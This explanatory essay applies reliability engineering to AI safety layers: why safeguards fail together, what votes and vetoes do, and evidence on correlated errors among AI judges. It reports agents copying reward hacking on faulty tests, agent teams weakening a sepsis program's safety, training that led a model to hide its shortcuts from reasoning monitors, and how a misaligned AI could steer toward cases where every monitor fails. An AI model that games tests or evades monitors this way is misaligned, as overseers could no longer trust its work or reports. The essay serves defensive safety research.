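*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry check. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

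Using different languages did little to make the failures independent. Shape of Code counts 426 cases where two or more Pascal programs failed, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. There were only 429 joint failures in all, so at least 416 cases must have caused two or more programs to fail in each of the three languages.

### Why separate work fails together

Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Eckhardt and Lee published a model in December 1985, a month before Knight and Leveson's journal paper. In their model, difficulty alone is enough to make separate programs fail together.

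Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular case. On that case, two programs written separately fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ². But θ differs from case to case, and averaging θ² over all the cases gives:

P(two fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence predicts only the first term. The second is zero if every case is equally hard and positive otherwise. Similarly, if two students take an exam in separate rooms and one gets a question wrong, the question was probably hard, so the other student is more likely to have got it wrong too.

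To apply this to alignment, suppose that each of ten methods fails 90% of the time on the 1% of cases that are hard, and 0.1% of the time on the other 99%.

- One method fails in about 1% of cases: 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01.
- Two methods both fail in about 0.81% of cases. Independence predicts 0.01%.
- All ten fail in about 0.35% of cases, because 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0035. Independence predicts about one case in 10²⁰.

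Tested alone, each method looks 99% reliable, but when one fails, the next also fails 81% of the time. Each further method of the same kind removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, and it takes 22 methods to get the risk below 0.1%. If every method always failed on the hard cases, which is close to Wentworth's objection, the risk would stay at 1%.

Adding a different kind of method helps much more. Suppose a method fails on half of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones. On its own, it is more than five times as likely to fail as any of the original ten, but adding it to them halves the chance of total failure. Achieving the same reduction with methods of the original kind would take six or seven more. This is a numerical example of Millidge's advice to ask how correlated a method is with the existing safeguards.

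Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs written in different ways, which may tend to fail on different cases. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. When it is, two methods fail together less often than independence predicts. Bishop describes a real example from reactor shutdown programs. One program had a fault that, when triggered, always produced a 1 instead of a 0. The corresponding fault in another program always produced a 0 instead of a 1, so the two faults could never make both programs wrong on the same case.

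That is a reason to pair AI safeguards that have opposite biases. For example, a monitor that flags unfamiliar plans too often would complement one that flags familiar plans too often.

### Votes and layers

Machine-learning researchers have a similar formula for ensembles. Suppose *k* models make errors with variance *s*², and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is:

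*rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*k*

More models shrink only the second term, just as more layers do in the beta-factor model. An average of *n* independent models would have variance *s*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.5, ten models carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand carry less than two.

Results about votes don't transfer directly to layers, because a vote needs a majority of methods to be right, while only one layer has to hold. Hard cases make this difference large. When each method fails on a case 90% of the time, a majority of eleven methods will almost always be wrong. In the example above, an eleven-way vote would therefore fail in about 1% of cases, no better than a single method. If the same eleven methods were used as layers, they would all fail in 0.31% of cases.

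Treating the effective number of votes as a number of layers is also a mistake. In the ten-layer example of the beta-factor model, the correlation between any two layers is only about 0.09, which gives 5.5 effective votes. All ten layers fail together one time in a hundred, whereas 5.5 independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only about three times in a million. The gap arises because one rare cause can disable every layer even when the average correlation between pairs is low.

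If any layer can stop an action, the layers' false alarms add up, a problem that voting avoids. Ten independent layers that each block 1% of harmless actions would together block nearly 10%. This is easiest to accept when stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. Delaying a train is worthwhile if it avoids a collision, and pausing an AI agent will often be worthwhile for the same reason. But people can't add layers so freely where a pause is itself dangerous, as it might be for an AI that runs a power grid.

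### What carries over to AI

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers build in diversity deliberately. They look for ways one cause could make several parts fail, then change the design. AI developers can do the same by listing what their safeguards share, such as a base model, training data, human raters, or a server that can switch them all off.

Safeguards that work in different ways usually protect better than safeguards of the same kind built by different people. Bishop gives the example of a nuclear plant, which has shutdown rods, boron in the water and a concrete containment building. Two shutdown programs written to the same wrong specification can both follow it perfectly and still fail, but the concrete doesn't depend on that specification. Similarly, two AI monitors trained on the same mistaken labels share their worst fault, however different their designs, while a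 limit on network access doesn't depend on the labels.

Different equipment can still share a weak part. The Sequoyah plant in Tennessee had both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps, partly so that one cause would not stop both kinds. In 1998, the packing failed in both.

Separation also helps. An NRC review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. The review was preliminary, and it may have missed some of these cases because the records cover each reactor separately. For AI, separation might mean that different people control different safeguards, with separate passwords and servers, so that no single error or break-in disables them all.

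The third lesson is to measure dependence directly. Developers would run every safeguard on the same cases and divide the rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. Bishop calls this ratio the dependency factor. It is 1 for independent failures and about 81 for two methods in the hard-case example. The tests have to include cases that an earlier layer would have stopped, so that developers can see how the later layers handle them. They also need enough hard cases. If 1% of cases are hard, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the safeguards would look almost independent.

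AI developers lack the long failure records that nuclear engineers have. The pump estimates draw on fifteen years of data from many plants, yet Ma and colleagues warn that joint failures are becoming too rare to estimate well. AI companies replace their models within months, and a new model may fail in different ways. Testing can't easily make up for this, because showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10 billion uses would take about 30 billion uses without a failure. Millidge's formula gives that failure rate for ten mediocre layers without any test of the whole system, so the result depends heavily on whether the layers are independent.

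A misaligned AI might also adapt to the methods, which the causes of failure in a power plant don't do. The share of hard cases would then depend partly on the AI. If it learned to steer half of its attempts toward cases where each method fails 90% of the time, all ten methods would fail in about 17% of attempts, up from 0.35%, even though no method had become worse.

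## Evidence on whether AI safety methods and AI checkers fail together

AI safeguards don't have long failure records, so the evidence on how often they fail together is indirect. Some of it is expert judgment about which conditions would defeat which methods. The rest comes from experiments that count AI models' mistakes, mostly on ordinary tasks.

### Seven methods and seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai rate seven alignment methods:

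- **Training on human feedback.** People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- **Training on AI feedback.** Another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training.** A weaker supervisor labels the training data for a more capable model, in the hope that the student will outperform its teacher.
- **Debate.** Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The method assumes that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood.
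- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- **Iterated amplification.** A person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.
- **Scientist AI.** This proposed system would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

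Dung and Mai then ask whether each method would be vulnerable under seven conditions. Developers may be unwilling to use a method that is expensive or reduces performance. AI capabilities may rise very high or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to fake good behavior, and several AIs may collude. Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave in many other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging a piece of work may be about as hard as doing it. Finally, a model that behaves well in training may generalize dangerously to new situations.

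| Method | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
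| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no* | no* | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear* | no | unclear | no | no | no |

"Yes" means vulnerable. An asterisk marks a rating that the paper's text contradicts. The text calls iterated amplification prone to deception and collusion and counts capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI.

The first three methods fit easily into the way companies already train models, and they share almost all their failure modes. A developer who used all three would still be unprotected against five of the seven conditions. Adding debate would reduce that to four, and adding representation engineering instead would reduce it to two. With both, only dangerous generalization would be left. Debate and representation engineering would therefore largely make up for each other's weaknesses, if developers can combine them. Dung and Mai know of no highly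 capable general model trained with debate, so they want more research on whether it can fit into current training.

Six of the seven methods are vulnerable to dangerous generalization, which resembles Wentworth's objection that most ideas fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai slightly understate this in their discussion, where they list early deception as the only weakness of representation engineering. Their detailed rating also includes dangerous generalization, because training a model on its internal signs of deception might teach it to deceive better. The seventh method, Scientist AI, avoids this problem, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it.

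These ratings are the judgments of two people, who call them exploratory and uncertain. For example, they rate AI feedback as vulnerable to emergent misalignment mainly because it resembles human feedback. "Vulnerable" means only that the method has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Two vulnerable methods might still fail on different occasions, so we can't calculate the correlation between their failures from the table.

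Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety testing and governance, so their table provides little evidence about what Millidge calls containment, where the Swiss cheese model fits best. They consider the omitted methods promising because these methods work so differently from the seven in the table.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Developers often use AI models to judge the work of other models. They sometimes use several judges from different companies, hoping that the judges will make different mistakes. Researchers can test whether they do by giving the judges the same questions.

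Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for effective votes the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

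Ambiguous questions explain little of this shortfall. Kohli grouped the pairs by how much people disagreed about them and simulated independent judges within each group. This accounted for only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. The hard-case model may still apply, but the cases that are hard for the judges are often not the ones people disagree about. For example, the judges all tended to label pairs as contradictions when people did not, which produced about half of the errors on pairs that every judge got wrong.

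All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Multiplying their error rates together predicts about one pair in 25,000, so they all failed together about 1,300 times as often as independent judges would have. If a single correct judge is enough, though, the nine together still fail on only 5.1% of pairs, compared with 32% for the average judge.

Using judges from different companies helped only a little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges in the same model family and 0.39 between judges in different families. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli had the judges reason step by step before answering, the effective number of votes fell to 1.94. People also share errors, but less often, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to 5.8 independent ones on the same questions.

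In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same problem across hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, which matters most for voting, but not how often both are wrong, which matters for layers.

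More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If this trend continues, better checkers will also be less independent.

The trend also appears in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The three judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models averaged 66% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.20, and were equivalent to 2.8 independent judges.

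The small models are not better safeguards, though, because these averages imply that two of them would both be wrong in about 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for two of the leading models. The effective number of votes measures how much a group adds to one of its members, and a single leading model is already much more accurate than a single small one.

Mixing leading and small models is more promising. The errors of a leading model and a small one had an average correlation of only 0.07, and adding the five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models on these cases (91.5% against 93.3%), but more accurate on a dataset made for safety training (71.3% against 68.0%).

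A checker can also share errors with the model it checks. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks it as correct. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A company that uses one of its own models to monitor another may have the same problem.

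All these experiments count wrong answers to questions, not safety failures. Even on the safety dataset, the judges only compared two pieces of text, and no model was trying to get a harmful action past them. Monitors that look for sabotage might share more or fewer blind spots than these judges do. The results do show that having different developers is poor evidence that two models make independent errors.

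### Votes and vetoes

The way developers combine their checkers matters a lot, as a benchmark of Colombian law shows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

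Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote was wrong on 48 questions, and on 43 of those at least one model had the correct answer. Every model was wrong on the other five, one of which depended on a document that the models had not seen. If the models' errors were independent, they would all be wrong together on about one question in three billion. A vote wastes most of the diversity in this group because it ignores a correct minority.

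Safety layers can use that diversity by giving every checker a veto. Nobody then has to know in advance which checker is right, but the false alarms add up. If all 15 models had to approve each answer, and each model rejected any option it would not have chosen itself, a wrong answer could have passed on at most five of the 305 questions, but the models would also have blocked the correct answer on 210.

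If ten checkers each wrongly object to 5% of good actions and their mistakes are independent, together they would stop about 40% of good actions (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). To keep the total at 5%, each checker could wrongly object to only about one in 200 good actions, and a checker that objects so rarely will usually miss more bad ones. Correlation between false alarms helps, because ten checkers that always wrongly objected to the same actions would stop only 5% of good actions. Ideally, the checkers would raise the same false alarms but miss different bad actions.

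They can also require more than one objection to stop an action. Suppose each of the ten checkers catches half of all harmful actions and errs independently. If one objection is enough, about one harmful action in 1,000 gets through. If two are required, about 11 in 1,000 get through, but the share of good actions stopped falls from 40% to 9%. They can also have a person review any action that draws an objection, which works as long as people have time to look at 40% of what the AI does.

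### Layers that change one another

The calculations so far treat each checker as a fixed component that works alone. In practice, a layer's failure rate can depend on which other layers are present, because AI agents read each other's work, respond to being part of a team, and learn from the safeguards that developers use in training.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up cheating from each other. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass it only by writing code that produced that answer, which the instructions forbade. Among agents from one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

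Two such agents would both cheat about 0.5% of the time if they acted independently, but about 6.6% of the time if the second sees the first one's cheating succeed. Tests of a single agent would not reveal this increase, because the model itself is unchanged.

Cheating programs can lead other agents to cheat even after a checker rejects them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheating programs, which makes it an excellent layer by itself. But the rejected programs stayed in the team's shared record, and of the 172 agents that then saw one, 59 cheated. The rejected code showed them how to pass the faulty test. A safer design might keep rejected work away from other agents and have checkers reach their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

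Some countermeasures reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But once the system had accepted the cheating, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Starting afresh also helped. Agents who had seen cheating accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

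Vaid planted the first cheater in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheating and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheating far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Agents can also weaken a team's safety by leaving the checking to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much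 safety to give up.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's general ability or from the team's behavior on another task.

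Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they noticed. Differences in these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task, however, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

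Extra reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. This counts against Nardo's rule of thumb that an assemblage gets safer as it grows. Suppose one checker working alone misses 10% of problems, but two checkers who rely on each other miss 40% each. Even if their misses are independent, 16% of problems will get past both, so adding the second checker has made the system worse.

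The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead for the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents. The safety lead helped mostly by restoring the testing and fixing, while the written requirements seem to have made the agents more cautious in general. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may need something different.

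One safeguard can also disable another during training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers or monitors check it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected this written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% during the run, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

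Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these signs track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often.

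Live monitoring, audits before release and investigations after an incident may all use a model's written reasoning, so they can fail from a common cause. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which would weaken all three checks at once even if no developer made a mistake in training. Neither limits on what a model can access nor tools that examine its internal activity would fail for this reason.
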